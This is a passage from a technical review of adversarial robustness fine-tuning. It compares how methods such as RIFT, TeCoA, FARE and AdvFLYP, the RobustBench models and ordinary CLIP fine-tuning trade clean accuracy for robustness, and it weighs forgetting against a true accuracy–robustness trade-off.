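Their own method, Robust Informative Fine-Tuning (RIFT), leaves the parameters free to move and tries to preserve the model's features, the list of numbers it computes from a text before choosing a label. Let $S$ be the features from the model in training, $T$ the features from a frozen copy of the pretrained model, and $Y$ the correct label. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. RIFT tries to maximise

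$$I(S;\,Y,T)=I(S;Y)+I(S;T\mid Y)$$

The term $I(S;Y)$ is large when the features predict the label. The term $I(S;T\mid Y)$ is large when, among texts with the same label, the features predict those of the original model.

Nobody can compute the second term directly for a large model, so RIFT replaces it with a matching task. The algorithm takes $N$ texts with the same label, and the frozen model computes features $t_1,\dots,t_N$ from the clean versions. The model in training computes features $\hat s_i$ from an adversarially altered version of text $i$. The loss is

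$$L_{\text{info}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{f(\hat s_i,\,t_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{f(\hat s_i,\,t_j)}}$$

where $f$ is a learned similarity score. The loss is low when the features of each altered text match those of its own original better than those of the other texts. If they revealed nothing about which original was theirs, the loss would be $\log N$. Training minimises this loss, multiplied by a weight α, together with the usual adversarial loss.

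RIFT lets the features change during fine-tuning as long as they remain informative about the pretrained model's features. It matches texts only within the same label because matching across all labels would spread the features evenly over the space and make the classes harder to separate. In eight comparisons, matching within a label gave 0.7 to 2.2 points more robust accuracy than matching across all labels.

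### How much clean accuracy RIFT restored

Dong and colleagues tested the models against two attacks that swap words for synonyms. The genetic attack generates many altered versions of a text and keeps those most likely to cause an error, while PWWS chooses which words to replace based on their importance to the model's answer. The ordinary models in the table are controls.

| Task and model | Fine-tuning | Clean accuracy (%) | Genetic attack (%) | PWWS attack (%) |
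|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, BERT | Ordinary | 93.1 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| | Adversarial | 78.1 | 74.8 | 68.3 |
| | RIFT | 78.3 | 77.2 | 70.1 |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | Ordinary | 94.9 | 42.1 | 45.6 |
| | Adversarial | 80.1 | 70.3 | 63.3 |
| | RIFT | 84.2 | 73.5 | 66.3 |
| SNLI, BERT | Ordinary | 89.2 | 40.1 | 19.4 |
| | Adversarial | 79.4 | 75.7 | 72.9 |
| | RIFT | 80.4 | 77.5 | 74.3 |
| SNLI, RoBERTa | Ordinary | 91.3 | 43.4 | 20.4 |
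| | Adversarial | 87.1 | 82.6 | 79.9 |
| | RIFT | 87.9 | 83.5 | 81.1 |

RIFT improved both clean and robust accuracy in every case, but it restored only 1% to 28% of the lost clean accuracy. For BERT, it recovered 0.2 of the 15.0 points lost on IMDB and 1.0 of the 9.8 lost on SNLI. For RoBERTa, it recovered 4.1 of 14.8 points on IMDB and 0.8 of 4.2 on SNLI.

The 1% figure is uncertain because the paper gives two clean accuracies for adversarially fine-tuned BERT on IMDB, 78.1% and 74.6%. If 74.6% is correct, RIFT recovered 20% of the loss. But 78.1% is more plausible, because 74.6% is slightly below the same model's accuracy under the genetic attack.

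Forgetting may reduce accuracy by more than these gains, because RIFT may preserve only part of what the model knew. However, giving RIFT more weight didn't help much. BERT's best clean accuracy at any weight was 78.4% on IMDB and 80.6% on SNLI. Some of the gains may also not come from reduced forgetting, since an extra matching task could improve training in other ways.

One comparison supports the claim that adversarial fine-tuning makes forgetting worse. When Dong and colleagues added the matching task to fine-tuning of RoBERTa on IMDB, clean accuracy rose by 4.1 points in adversarial fine-tuning but by about 0.3 points in ordinary fine-tuning. However, the ordinarily fine-tuned model was already right 95% of the time, so it had much less room to improve.

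The difference between the two tasks fits a trade-off better than forgetting. An average film review allows about $6^{108}$ combinations of synonyms, and an average SNLI input only about $6.5^4$, or 1,800. Both models lost more clean accuracy on the reviews, where they had to withstand many more changes. The tasks differ in other ways too, so this is only suggestive. On this evidence, forgetting probably explains some of the clean loss in these language models, but Dong and colleagues haven't shown that it explains most of the loss.

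### Zero-shot classification with CLIP

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a list of features. It learned from 400 million images with captions to produce similar features for an image and its own caption. To use it as a classifier, a researcher writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP chooses the caption that best matches the image. With $f(x)$ for the features of image $x$ and $g(t_k)$ for those of the caption for class $k$, the probability of that class is

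$$p(k\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(\cos(f(x),g(t_k))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(\cos(f(x),g(t_j))/\tau\big)}$$

The cosine similarity, $\cos$, is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The constant $\tau$ sets how strongly the probabilities favour the best match. Because anyone can write new captions, CLIP can classify images in a new dataset without training on it.

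An attack on an image moves its features away from those of the correct caption. In *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025) measured an average similarity of 0.285 between ImageNet images and the captions for their classes. An attack on the class label lowered the average to 0.120.

### Ways to make CLIP robust

The main methods fine-tune only the image encoder. TeCoA, the earliest, applies the standard min–max objective to the classifier above. The attack makes the correct caption as unlikely as possible, and training makes it likely again. The objective has no term that keeps the model close to the original CLIP.

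Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, added such a tie. Their method, PMG-AFT, uses TeCoA's loss plus two penalties on the model's outputs, meaning its class probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x+\delta)\,\|\,p_0(x+\delta)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x+\delta)\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\big)$$

Here $p_\theta$ denotes the outputs of the model in training and $p_0$ those of the original CLIP. One penalty keeps the two models' outputs on attacked images close together, and the other keeps the outputs of the model in training on attacked images close to its outputs on clean ones, much as the TRADES loss does. The original CLIP has no defence, so its outputs on attacked images may be unreliable, although the attack targets the model in training and may fool the original less often.

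FARE, which *Robust CLIP* (2024) introduced, works on features and uses no labels:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\big\|f_\theta(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\big\|^2\Big]$$

Fine-tuning minimizes the distance between the features of an attacked image and those that the original CLIP, $f_0$, computes from the clean image. The possible attacks include leaving the image unchanged, so a low loss also guarantees that the features of clean images stay close to the original ones. If training used only clean images, the loss would be zero from the start and the model would not change.

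TGA-ZSR compares maps of where an image's features match the correct caption. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024), in *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need*, noticed that attacks shift these matches to the background or to another object. Their loss penalises the trained model when its map for either the attacked or the clean image differs from the original CLIP's map for the clean image.

AdvFLYP changes the training data as well. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), Xing, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on a million images and captions from the web, chosen to resemble its pretraining data, which are not public. They trained it to match each attacked image with its own caption among the 256 in a batch, the same matching task as in pretraining. The full version adds the two output penalties from PMG-AFT and two similar penalties on features.

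AdvFLYP is similar to replay, but its main loss uses only attacked images. A gain in clean accuracy therefore can't come from a smaller share of attacked images, as it can when replay adds clean examples.

### Clean and robust accuracy on 14 datasets

Xing and colleagues compared these methods on a small version of CLIP, with a perturbation limit of 1/255 in training and testing. They trained the other methods on the 1.2 million images of ImageNet. The table gives averages over 14 datasets not used in training, including food, cars, flowers and satellite images. AutoAttack is a stronger test than PGD because it combines several attacks.

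| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, PGD (%) | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.03 | 3.06 | 0.05 |
| TeCoA | 51.35 | 33.77 | 32.17 |
| PMG-AFT | 54.25 | 35.85 | 33.89 |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.28 | 37.93 | 0.07 |
| FARE | 59.45 | 21.92 | 20.97 |
| AdvFLYP, basic | 54.27 | 35.99 | 34.94 |
| AdvFLYP, full | 55.84 | 39.15 | 37.74 |

TeCoA lost 10.7 points of clean accuracy. The full version of AdvFLYP lost 6.2 and was also more robust, so at least 4.5 points of TeCoA's loss were not necessary for its robustness. FARE lost only 2.6 points, but it was much less robust than TeCoA, PMG-AFT and AdvFLYP under both attacks. When Xing and colleagues doubled the attack limit, FARE's robust accuracy fell to 3.4%, compared with 16.6% for TeCoA. Much of FARE's advantage on clean images here may come from its lower robustness.

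The losses on individual datasets look partly like forgetting. TeCoA lost about 5 points on pets and on two collections of everyday objects, subjects that ImageNet covers well, but 18 points on car models and 28 on dishes of food. Telling car models or dishes apart may also depend on details that a robust model has to ignore, so a trade-off between accuracy and robustness could produce the same pattern. But the full version of AdvFLYP lost only 4 points on cars and 14 on food, and was more robust than TeCoA on both. Forgetting would explain that difference well, because web images cover far more subjects than ImageNet.

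TGA-ZSR appeared to be among the most robust methods under PGD, but under AutoAttack it did no better than the undefended model. PGD uses gradients to decide how to change each pixel, and training can make those gradients less useful without making the model's predictions stable. Yu and colleagues had used PGD when they reported that TGA-ZSR improved robust accuracy by 9.58% over earlier methods.

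Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, report a very different result for TGA-ZSR, 28.9% under AutoAttack at the same limit. They fine-tuned on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller dataset with 200 classes, which may explain some of the gap. However, they also report higher accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet under AutoAttack (49.0%) than under PGD (47.9%), which is odd because AutoAttack is the stronger attack. Their own method, SAFT, builds on TGA-ZSR's loss, so its robustness needs an independent test too.

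### ImageNet and its variants

The most informative result in Xing and colleagues' paper comes from tests on ImageNet and four variants, which contain some or all of the same classes in different kinds of pictures. In this table, robust accuracy is measured against PGD attacks with a perturbation limit of 1/255, and all figures are percentages.

| Test images | Original CLIP, clean | PMG-AFT, clean | Full AdvFLYP, clean | PMG-AFT, robust | Full AdvFLYP, robust |
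|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.75 | 61.74 | 52.43 | 39.42 | 31.15 |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 65.10 | 59.94 | 60.40 | 40.95 | 42.45 |
| Photographs that standard models get wrong | 29.71 | 12.32 | 13.32 | 3.01 | 4.04 |
| Sketches | 39.47 | 36.91 | 37.07 | 25.07 | 25.36 |
| Objects at unusual angles and in unusual places | 33.28 | 21.47 | 22.36 | 9.61 | 10.72 |
| Average of the four variants | 41.89 | 32.66 | 33.29 | 19.66 | 20.64 |

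PMG-AFT, trained on attacked ImageNet pictures, became 2 points more accurate on clean ImageNet pictures and 9.2 points less accurate on the variants. Xing and colleagues conclude that the model has in some way memorised ImageNet. At first this looks like forgetting, because accuracy rose inside the fine-tuning domain and fell outside it.

The results for AdvFLYP make it doubtful that narrow training data caused most of PMG-AFT's loss on the variants. AdvFLYP never trained on ImageNet, and its training images resembled CLIP's own pretraining data. It still lost 8.6 points on the variants, only 0.6 fewer than PMG-AFT, and its robust accuracy was almost the same. It also lost 7.3 points on ImageNet itself, where it could not offset the loss by learning the dataset.

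Most of the loss on the variants therefore seems to come from something the two methods share, and the obvious candidate is the demand for robustness. This also fits the pattern across the variants. The losses were smallest on sketches and paintings, where a model that had forgotten every style except ordinary photographs should do worst. They were largest on difficult photographs, where a model that can use less of an image's detail would be expected to struggle. Forgetting remains possible, since attacked web images might also overwrite useful features, but the choice of training images can't explain much of this loss.

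### Controls fine-tuned on clean images

The main comparison by Xing and colleagues has no control model fine-tuned on clean images, so it can't separate the effect of the attacks from the effect of fine-tuning itself. Their appendix includes two controls, one trained on 100,000 clean ImageNet images and the other on 100,000 clean web images with captions. In the table, the ImageNet control is compared with TeCoA and PMG-AFT, and the web control with AdvFLYP. Negative losses in the table mean that accuracy rose.

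| Clean test images and method | Original (%) | Control (%) | After adversarial fine-tuning (%) | Loss from ordinary fine-tuning | Added loss from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 datasets, TeCoA | 62.03 | 60.46 | 51.35 | 1.57 | 9.11 |
| 14 datasets, PMG-AFT | 62.03 | 60.46 | 54.25 | 1.57 | 6.21 |
| 14 datasets, full AdvFLYP | 62.03 | 62.14 | 55.84 | −0.11 | 6.30 |
| ImageNet, PMG-AFT | 59.75 | 67.19 | 61.74 | −7.44 | 5.45 |
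| ImageNet, full AdvFLYP | 59.75 | 59.69 | 52.43 | 0.06 | 7.26 |

PMG-AFT gained 2 points of accuracy on ImageNet, but clean fine-tuning alone gained 7.4, so adding attacks to the training lowered accuracy by 5.5 points. On the 14 other datasets, clean fine-tuning did little harm, and the attacks account for most of the loss. After subtracting the effect of clean fine-tuning, PMG-AFT and the full version of AdvFLYP have almost the same loss, about 6 points.

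These controls are not a close match, because they used about a tenth as many images and half the learning rate. Xing and colleagues call them a preliminary experiment. A control trained on all of ImageNet might lose more accuracy on other datasets, in which case the attacks would account for less of the drop. The four variants have no control result, so the 9.2-point drop cannot be split in the same way. FARE needs no such control, because training on clean images with its objective would leave the model unchanged, so its whole 2.6-point drop is due to the attacks.

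Ordinary fine-tuning does much more harm when the dataset is narrower. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on clean images from Tiny-ImageNet, its accuracy rose on that dataset but fell on the others. They also found that the parameters moved further from their original values in adversarial fine-tuning than in ordinary fine-tuning, as one would expect from Dong and colleagues' account.

Zhang and colleagues report per-dataset scores for a control of this kind, and 13 of their test datasets also appear in Xing and colleagues' comparison. On these 13, the original CLIP averages 65.6% in Xing and colleagues' tests, the clean-tuned control 53.7% and TeCoA 42.6%. By this estimate, ordinary fine-tuning accounts for about half of TeCoA's 23-point loss, compared with roughly a seventh when the training data were ImageNet. The estimate combines two papers whose test procedures may differ, but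 the gap is large enough to suggest that narrow training data can make forgetting a major part of the total loss.

### Penalties on outputs and on features

If forgetting causes part of the loss, a penalty that keeps the fine-tuned model close to the original should restore clean accuracy without making the model less robust. Xing and colleagues added penalties on outputs and on features to both AdvFLYP and TeCoA. The results are averages over the 14 datasets.

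| Penalty | AdvFLYP, clean (%) | AdvFLYP, AutoAttack (%) | TeCoA, clean (%) | TeCoA, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.27 | 34.94 | 51.35 | 32.17 |
| On outputs | 53.86 | 37.40 | 54.25 | 33.89 |
| On features | 57.50 | 35.01 | 52.31 | 32.94 |
| On both | 55.84 | 37.74 | 54.22 | 33.88 |

In AdvFLYP, the feature penalty raised clean accuracy by 3.2 points and left robust accuracy unchanged, while the output penalty mainly improved robustness. In TeCoA, the output penalty improved both clean and robust accuracy more than the feature penalty did. Xing and colleagues suggest that attacks on matches between web images and captions distort features more than attacks on class labels do, so a feature penalty would have more distortion to correct.

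At least some of the 3.2-point gain comes from something other than preventing forgetting. Each penalty has two parts. One keeps the model close to the original CLIP, and the other keeps its responses to attacked and clean images close together, without reference to the original model. In a smaller test, Xing and colleagues removed the second part from both penalties, and they report that it matters especially for clean accuracy.

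The output penalty has also given inconsistent results across papers. Wang and colleagues found that PMG-AFT had 8.7% higher clean accuracy than TeCoA. It was 2.9 points higher in Xing and colleagues' tests, 0.2 points lower in Waseda and colleagues', and 5.7 points lower in Zhang and colleagues'. Differences in training data and attack limits don't explain the order of these results. Gains of a few points in a single paper are therefore weak evidence about either forgetting or a trade-off.

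A comparison by Waseda and colleagues gives better evidence that the original features matter. They used a version of CLIP that splits images into smaller patches than the one in Xing and colleagues' main tests. They trained it on ImageNet with attacks limited to 4/255 and tested it on 16 other datasets. Their method, QT-AFT, combines FARE's loss with a loss for matching attacked images to detailed captions written by another model. They also tried a version with class labels instead of captions.

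| Training loss | Clean, ImageNet (%) | Clean, other datasets (%) | AutoAttack, ImageNet (%) | AutoAttack, other datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only (TeCoA) | 63.3 | 43.3 | 32.8 | 21.8 |
| Original features only (FARE) | 50.6 | 50.3 | 20.0 | 22.4 |
| Original features and labels | 58.0 | 49.7 | 26.9 | 23.3 |
| Original features and captions (QT-AFT) | 51.9 | 51.6 | 19.6 | 25.8 |

Adding FARE's loss to training with labels raised clean accuracy on the other datasets by 6.4 points and robust accuracy by 1.5 points. A trade-off between clean and robust accuracy can't explain why both improved. Generally better training can't explain it either, because on ImageNet clean accuracy fell by 5.3 points and robust accuracy by 5.9. The model became less specialised in ImageNet and kept more of its abilities elsewhere, as expected if the added loss reduced forgetting.

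Tying features to the original CLIP's helped TeCoA much more here than in Xing and colleagues' test. This may be because FARE's loss uses the original CLIP's features for the clean image, whereas Xing and colleagues' penalty uses its features for the attacked image, which the attack may have distorted. The stronger attacks in training here may also have left more lost accuracy to recover. Waseda and colleagues tested only 1,000 images per dataset under AutoAttack, but a difference of 6.4 points averaged over 16 datasets is unlikely to be due to chance.

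### Captions and the text encoder

Several other recent methods train CLIP on more than class labels. SAFT, by Zhang and colleagues, attacks an image's similarity to five descriptions of its class at once, because an attack on a single caption often fails when the wording changes. On 15 datasets outside its training data, the two versions of SAFT had clean accuracies of 55.3% and 56.0%, compared with 52.7% for the clean-tuned control and 58.7% for FARE. Robust models can thus be more accurate than a control on clean images when the control has also lost much of its original accuracy.

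*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares eight methods after fine-tuning on the same collection of images and captions. TeCoA still had the lowest clean accuracy on most test datasets, and FARE did better than AdvFLYP on most of them, so the training objective affects clean accuracy even when the images are the same. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) examines how well CLIP's confidence reflects its accuracy. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) describes a test-time defence that leaves CLIP's parameters unchanged.

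Fine-tuning the text encoder for robustness can also lower image classification accuracy. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) applied FARE's idea to text, training the encoder to give a caption with one altered character the same features as the original caption. They started from a CLIP model with a robust image encoder and 74.7% clean accuracy on ImageNet. After fine-tuning with attacks that could change any character, clean accuracy fell to 65.5%, although the image encoder stayed the same.

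Changing one letter can turn "cat" into "car", and a text encoder trained to ignore that change will confuse the two classes even on clean images. Abad Rocamora and colleagues then barred changes that turn one English word into another. Image accuracy fell much less, and robustness to typos improved about as much as before. Much of the original loss was therefore a trade-off caused by an attack that could change the meaning, as in the striped example, where the attacker could change the correct label.

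With the ban on new words in place, training with one random character change per caption raised accuracy on attacked news items by 9.9 points. Training with a harmful change found by searching among 50 positions and 50 characters raised it by 18.7 points, so random typos gave just over half the benefit of the stronger attack.

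## Comparisons across many models and fine-tuning methods

The CLIP experiments tested a few methods on one family of models, so they can't show how common a loss of clean accuracy is. Larger comparisons can, but they cover different kinds of training. One compares published robust models with ordinary ones, and another covers 40 pretrained models fine-tuned for robustness. Two more study ordinary fine-tuning, with almost no noise or attacks in training, so they mainly show the effect of fine-tuning itself.

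### Published robust models beside ordinary ones

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, took all 186 adversarially trained models on it and compared their clean accuracy with that of ordinary models, a comparison that papers on robustness rarely make. The gap for each robust model is

$$\Delta_{\text{clean}}=a_{\text{robust}}-a_{\text{ordinary}}$$

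where both terms are clean accuracies, so a negative gap means the robust model is less accurate.

The result depends on which ordinary score is used as the second term, so Bunzel tried several. He took the best score, the median score and the median of the top ten from Papers with Code, a site that ranks published models. He also used the best score up to the year the robust model appeared, and the score of an ordinary model with the same architecture. He found an exact architecture match for 90 robust models and used a related architecture for another 94.

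The table gives gaps in percentage points. In the second track, the attacker may change the image by a total distance of 0.5, a weaker attack than changing every pixel by 8/255.

| Track | Robust models | Ten most robust, against median ordinary model | Ten most robust, against best ordinary model | All exact architecture matches (number) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | −5.1 | −5.9 | −7.9 (41) |
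| CIFAR-10, distance 0.5 | 20 | −4.9 | −5.7 | −4.0 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | −15.1 | −21.2 | −14.0 (10) |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | −4.6 | −13.1 | −8.5 (30) |

Nearly all of these robust models are less accurate on clean data than ordinary models. Even the ten most robust models on each track were on average 4.6 to 15.1 points less accurate than the median ordinary model. At least three robust models were more accurate than the ordinary model matched to their architecture, but by 0.4 points or less, and two of them were matched only to a related architecture.

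The gap has narrowed since 2020. Each yearly figure compares the average of the robust models published that year with the best ordinary model up to then.

| Year | CIFAR-10, robust (%) | CIFAR-10, best ordinary (%) | Gap | ImageNet, robust (%) | ImageNet, best ordinary (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.1 | 93.6 | −6.4 | – | 80.6 | – |
| 2019 | 87.0 | 99.4 | −12.4 | 62.6 | 87.5 | −25.0 |
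| 2020 | 84.6 | 99.5 | −14.9 | 60.3 | 90.2 | −30.0 |
| 2021 | 88.4 | 99.5 | −11.1 | – | 90.2 | – |
| 2022 | 87.5 | 99.5 | −12.0 | 72.6 | 91.0 | −18.4 |
| 2023 | 93.2 | 99.5 | −6.3 | 75.9 | 91.0 | −15.1 |
| 2024 | 91.4 | 99.5 | −8.1 | 77.4 | 91.0 | −13.7 |

The best ordinary models' scores barely changed after 2020, so the gap narrowed almost entirely because robust models became more accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-10 the gap was as small in 2018 as in 2023, but only because the best ordinary model listed for 2018 was much less accurate. The averages also depend on which models researchers submitted each year, and the newest model in the comparison is from 2024.

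### Differences in architecture, data and compute

Much of the gap between robust models and the best ordinary models exists because the latter use stronger designs and more data. On ImageNet, the 30 robust models averaged 17.9 points below the best ordinary model but only 8.5 points below ordinary models with the same architecture.

The comparisons between related architectures are less reliable. Bunzel compared robust versions of WideResNet-70-16 with an ordinary version of the smaller WideResNet-40-8, which scores 95.34% on CIFAR-10. An ordinary WideResNet-70-16 would probably score higher, so the comparison likely understates the accuracy gap.

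The CIFAR-100 results seem to contain a mistake in the other direction. The most robust model scores 75.13%, supposedly 20.21 points below its match. That puts the match at 95.34%, exactly the smaller network's score on CIFAR-10, which is the easier dataset. WideResNet-28-10, another ordinary network of the same family, scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap 5.6 points. The average gap over all CIFAR-100 matches, 17.5 points, is therefore probably too large. The average for exact matches, 14.0 points, is safer, although it comes from only ten models.

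Extra training data can widen or narrow the accuracy gap between ordinary and robust models. Bunzel tried to exclude ordinary models that had used extra data, but the best score stayed the same on every track. On ImageNet, that score belongs to CoCa, which learned from a huge collection of captioned web images, so the filter clearly missed some models. Including them widens the gap. But about a quarter of the robust models in the two 8/255 CIFAR tracks also used extra data, which can narrow the gap to an ordinary model trained only on the standard images.

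Differences in compute are harder to allow for. According to *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), computing a ten-step attack on every training image makes training take about ten times as much compute. A developer could use that compute to train a larger ordinary model instead, so comparing models trained with equal compute might show a bigger loss than comparing models with the same architecture. Bunzel also took some ImageNet scores from an older training recipe when a better one was available, which understates how accurate the ordinary models can be.

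With these reservations, adversarially trained image classifiers typically lose roughly 4 to 14 points of clean accuracy at the usual attack limits. We can't determine the cause from these figures, because the comparison mixes models trained from scratch, which had nothing to forget, with models fine-tuned after ordinary pretraining. Each robust model also differs from the model it is compared with in more than the use of attacks in training, because different groups trained them with different recipes. And all the tests use images from the training domain, so they can't show whether accuracy falls further on other domains, as we would expect if the models were forgetting.

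### Robustness fine-tuning of 40 pretrained models

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* compares robustness fine-tuning across 40 pretrained image models, two adversarial losses (the standard min–max objective and TRADES), three fine-tuning procedures and six datasets, which makes 1,440 combinations. The attack limit is 4/255. The tests include clean images, three kinds of attack and everyday corruptions such as blur and snow.

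Models pretrained in the ordinary way on labelled images did best overall when fine-tuning ran for 50 passes through the data and could change all parameters. Models that had already gone through adversarial pretraining clearly did best when fine-tuning ran for only five passes, or for 50 passes that trained only the output layer.

The slow start that Ngnawé and colleagues observed at the same attack limit could explain the difference. After only five passes, a model without robust pretraining may have barely begun to learn the new task.

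All 1,440 combinations use an adversarial loss, so there is no control fine-tuned on clean images. The results can help a developer choose a model and a procedure, but they don't show how much the attacks used in fine-tuning lower accuracy on clean images.

### Mean robustness improvement

*Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) studies ordinary fine-tuning. It uses "robustness" to mean accuracy on out-of-domain test sets, with no attacker involved.

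The benchmark uses eight datasets derived from ImageNet or sharing its classes. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs chosen to resemble the original ones, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that a standard model gets wrong. ImageNet-R has paintings, toys and other renditions, ImageNet-Sketch has black-and-white sketches, and ObjectNet shows objects from unusual angles and in unusual places. The last three datasets are altered versions of ImageNet's validation photographs. ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing use software to turn them into cartoons and drawings, and ImageNet-C corrupts them as in Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark.

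A model is fine-tuned on one of the eight and tested on the other seven. If $A_i^{(j)}$ is its accuracy on dataset $j$ after fine-tuning on dataset $i$, and $A_{\text{pre}}^{(j)}$ its accuracy before, then

$$RI_i=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{j\neq i}\Big(A_i^{(j)}-A_{\text{pre}}^{(j)}\Big),\qquad mRI=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}RI_i$$

$RI_i$ is the average change after fine-tuning on dataset $i$, and mean robustness improvement, $mRI$, averages this over all eight choices.

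Here is the calculation for a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-R.

| Test set | Before (%) | After (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 66.4 | 59.2 | −7.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 15.0 | 20.9 | +5.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 28.0 | 46.7 | +18.7 |
| ObjectNet | 33.0 | 32.0 | −1.0 |
| ImageNet-Cartoon | 66.2 | 61.3 | −4.9 |
| ImageNet-Drawing | 39.1 | 51.4 | +12.3 |
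| ImageNet-C | 56.0 | 52.0 | −4.0 |

The seven changes add up to 19.8, an average improvement of 2.8 points. Across the eight fine-tuning datasets, the improvements are 2.9, −4.0, 2.8, 4.4, −2.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 5.9, with a mean of 1.3.

A model can have a positive score and still lose accuracy on some test sets. The gain in this example comes mainly from sketches and drawings, and ImageNet-R also contains drawings and shares some images with ImageNet-Sketch. On the other five test sets, the model lost 2.2 points on average.

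### A comparison with corrupted images

Fine-tuning on ImageNet-C counts as robustness fine-tuning because its images are corrupted. Hwang and colleagues also fine-tuned the same model on the clean ImageNet validation photographs from which ImageNet-C was made. They don't compare the two results directly, but the results together come close to the control experiment that most studies lack. The table leaves out the cartoons and drawings because these were also made from the validation photographs.

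| Test set | Original (%) | Fine-tuned on clean photographs (%) | Fine-tuned on corrupted versions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 66.4 | 66.9 | 61.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 15.0 | 23.3 | 13.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 38.0 | 40.9 | 37.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 28.0 | 29.5 | 25.1 |
| ObjectNet | 33.0 | 37.2 | 27.7 |
| Average | 36.1 | 39.6 | 33.0 |

Clean fine-tuning raised average accuracy by 3.5 points, while fine-tuning on corrupted images lowered it by 3.1, a difference of 6.6 points. Part of this difference may come from longer training rather than from the corruptions. ImageNet-C has 75 corrupted versions of each photograph, so the same number of passes over the data can mean many times more training steps.

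A CLIP model pretrained on LAION-2B, a set of two billion captioned web images, gave the opposite result. It lost an average of 23.3 points on the seven other test sets after clean fine-tuning and 12.9 after fine-tuning on corrupted images. Here the much larger number of training images may have helped more than the corruptions hurt.

### Large pretraining datasets and large losses

Hwang and colleagues' main result is that models pretrained on the largest datasets lost the most accuracy. The table shows accuracy averaged over the eight datasets. The first set of results uses plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient, with a learning rate of 0.001. The second uses AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each parameter separately, with a learning rate of 0.00001. OpenAI's dataset is the one used to train the original CLIP.

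| Pretraining data | Before (%) | After, SGD (%) | mRI, SGD | After, AdamW (%) | mRI, AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 42.7 | 44.0 | +1.3 | 44.4 | +1.7 |
| ImageNet, about 21,000 classes | 57.8 | 52.3 | −5.5 | 55.6 | −2.2 |
| OpenAI, 400 million images | 60.6 | 22.6 | −38.0 | 54.9 | −5.7 |
| LAION-2B, 2 billion images | 61.5 | 23.4 | −38.1 | 56.7 | −4.8 |

With SGD, the two CLIP models went from the most accurate to the least accurate by a wide margin. The model pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet started only a few points lower and lost far less, so the CLIP models' high starting accuracy probably doesn't explain their drop.

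Hwang and colleagues tested several other explanations. The CLIP models learned the new data more slowly than the ImageNet model and still collapsed early, which is evidence against simple overfitting. Unusual picture styles didn't explain the loss either, because fine-tuning on ordinary ImageNet photographs caused a similar one. The CLIP models' loss was largest with only a few fine-tuning images per class and shrank as the number grew.

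CLIP models of one architecture scored −7.3, −23.8 and −33.0 after pretraining on 100 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION images, respectively. Because these models share CLIP's training method, the comparison is good evidence that dataset size matters under these settings. Architecture matters too. Among CLIP models pretrained on LAION-2B, a convolutional network scored −16.9, about half the loss of a vision transformer at −37.4.

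They also looked for the part of the network responsible for the collapse. One layer in the sixth block changed especially strongly in the CLIP models, but freezing it during fine-tuning didn't prevent the collapse. The score was worse with the layer frozen (−50.1) than without freezing (−38.1).

The choice of optimiser and learning rate has a much larger effect. With AdamW at the low learning rate, the LAION-2B model lost 4.8 points instead of 38.1 and still reached 99.7% on its fine-tuning data. AdamW at 0.001 caused severe losses in every model, including a loss of 30.5 points in the one pretrained on the smaller ImageNet. Lower learning rates with SGD reduced the losses, but the LAION-2B model had still lost much more than the ImageNet models by the time it had learned the new data.

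The revised paper from 2025 keeps its main claim about large datasets but limits the collapse to CLIP models and versions of them already fine-tuned on ImageNet. It also reports that the size of the loss depends on the fine-tuning settings. With the better settings, the CLIP models still lose the most, but the differences are only a few points.

With AdamW at the low learning rate, the LAION-2B model ended up the most accurate of the four, so on this evidence a developer who uses sensible settings has little reason to avoid it. The revised abstract should have dropped its suggestion that the strongest pretrained model may be a poor starting point because it ends up less accurate.

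In robustness fine-tuning, a poorly chosen learning rate can reduce accuracy more than most of the attacks and noise described so far. A 30-point drop in accuracy after fine-tuning may therefore be due entirely to the learning rate.

### Seven fine-tuning methods traced during training

Li and colleagues also studied ordinary fine-tuning, measuring how robust accuracy changes while a model learns a new task from clean images. The trade-off they report is therefore a loss of robustness as clean accuracy rises, not a loss of clean accuracy caused by training for robustness.

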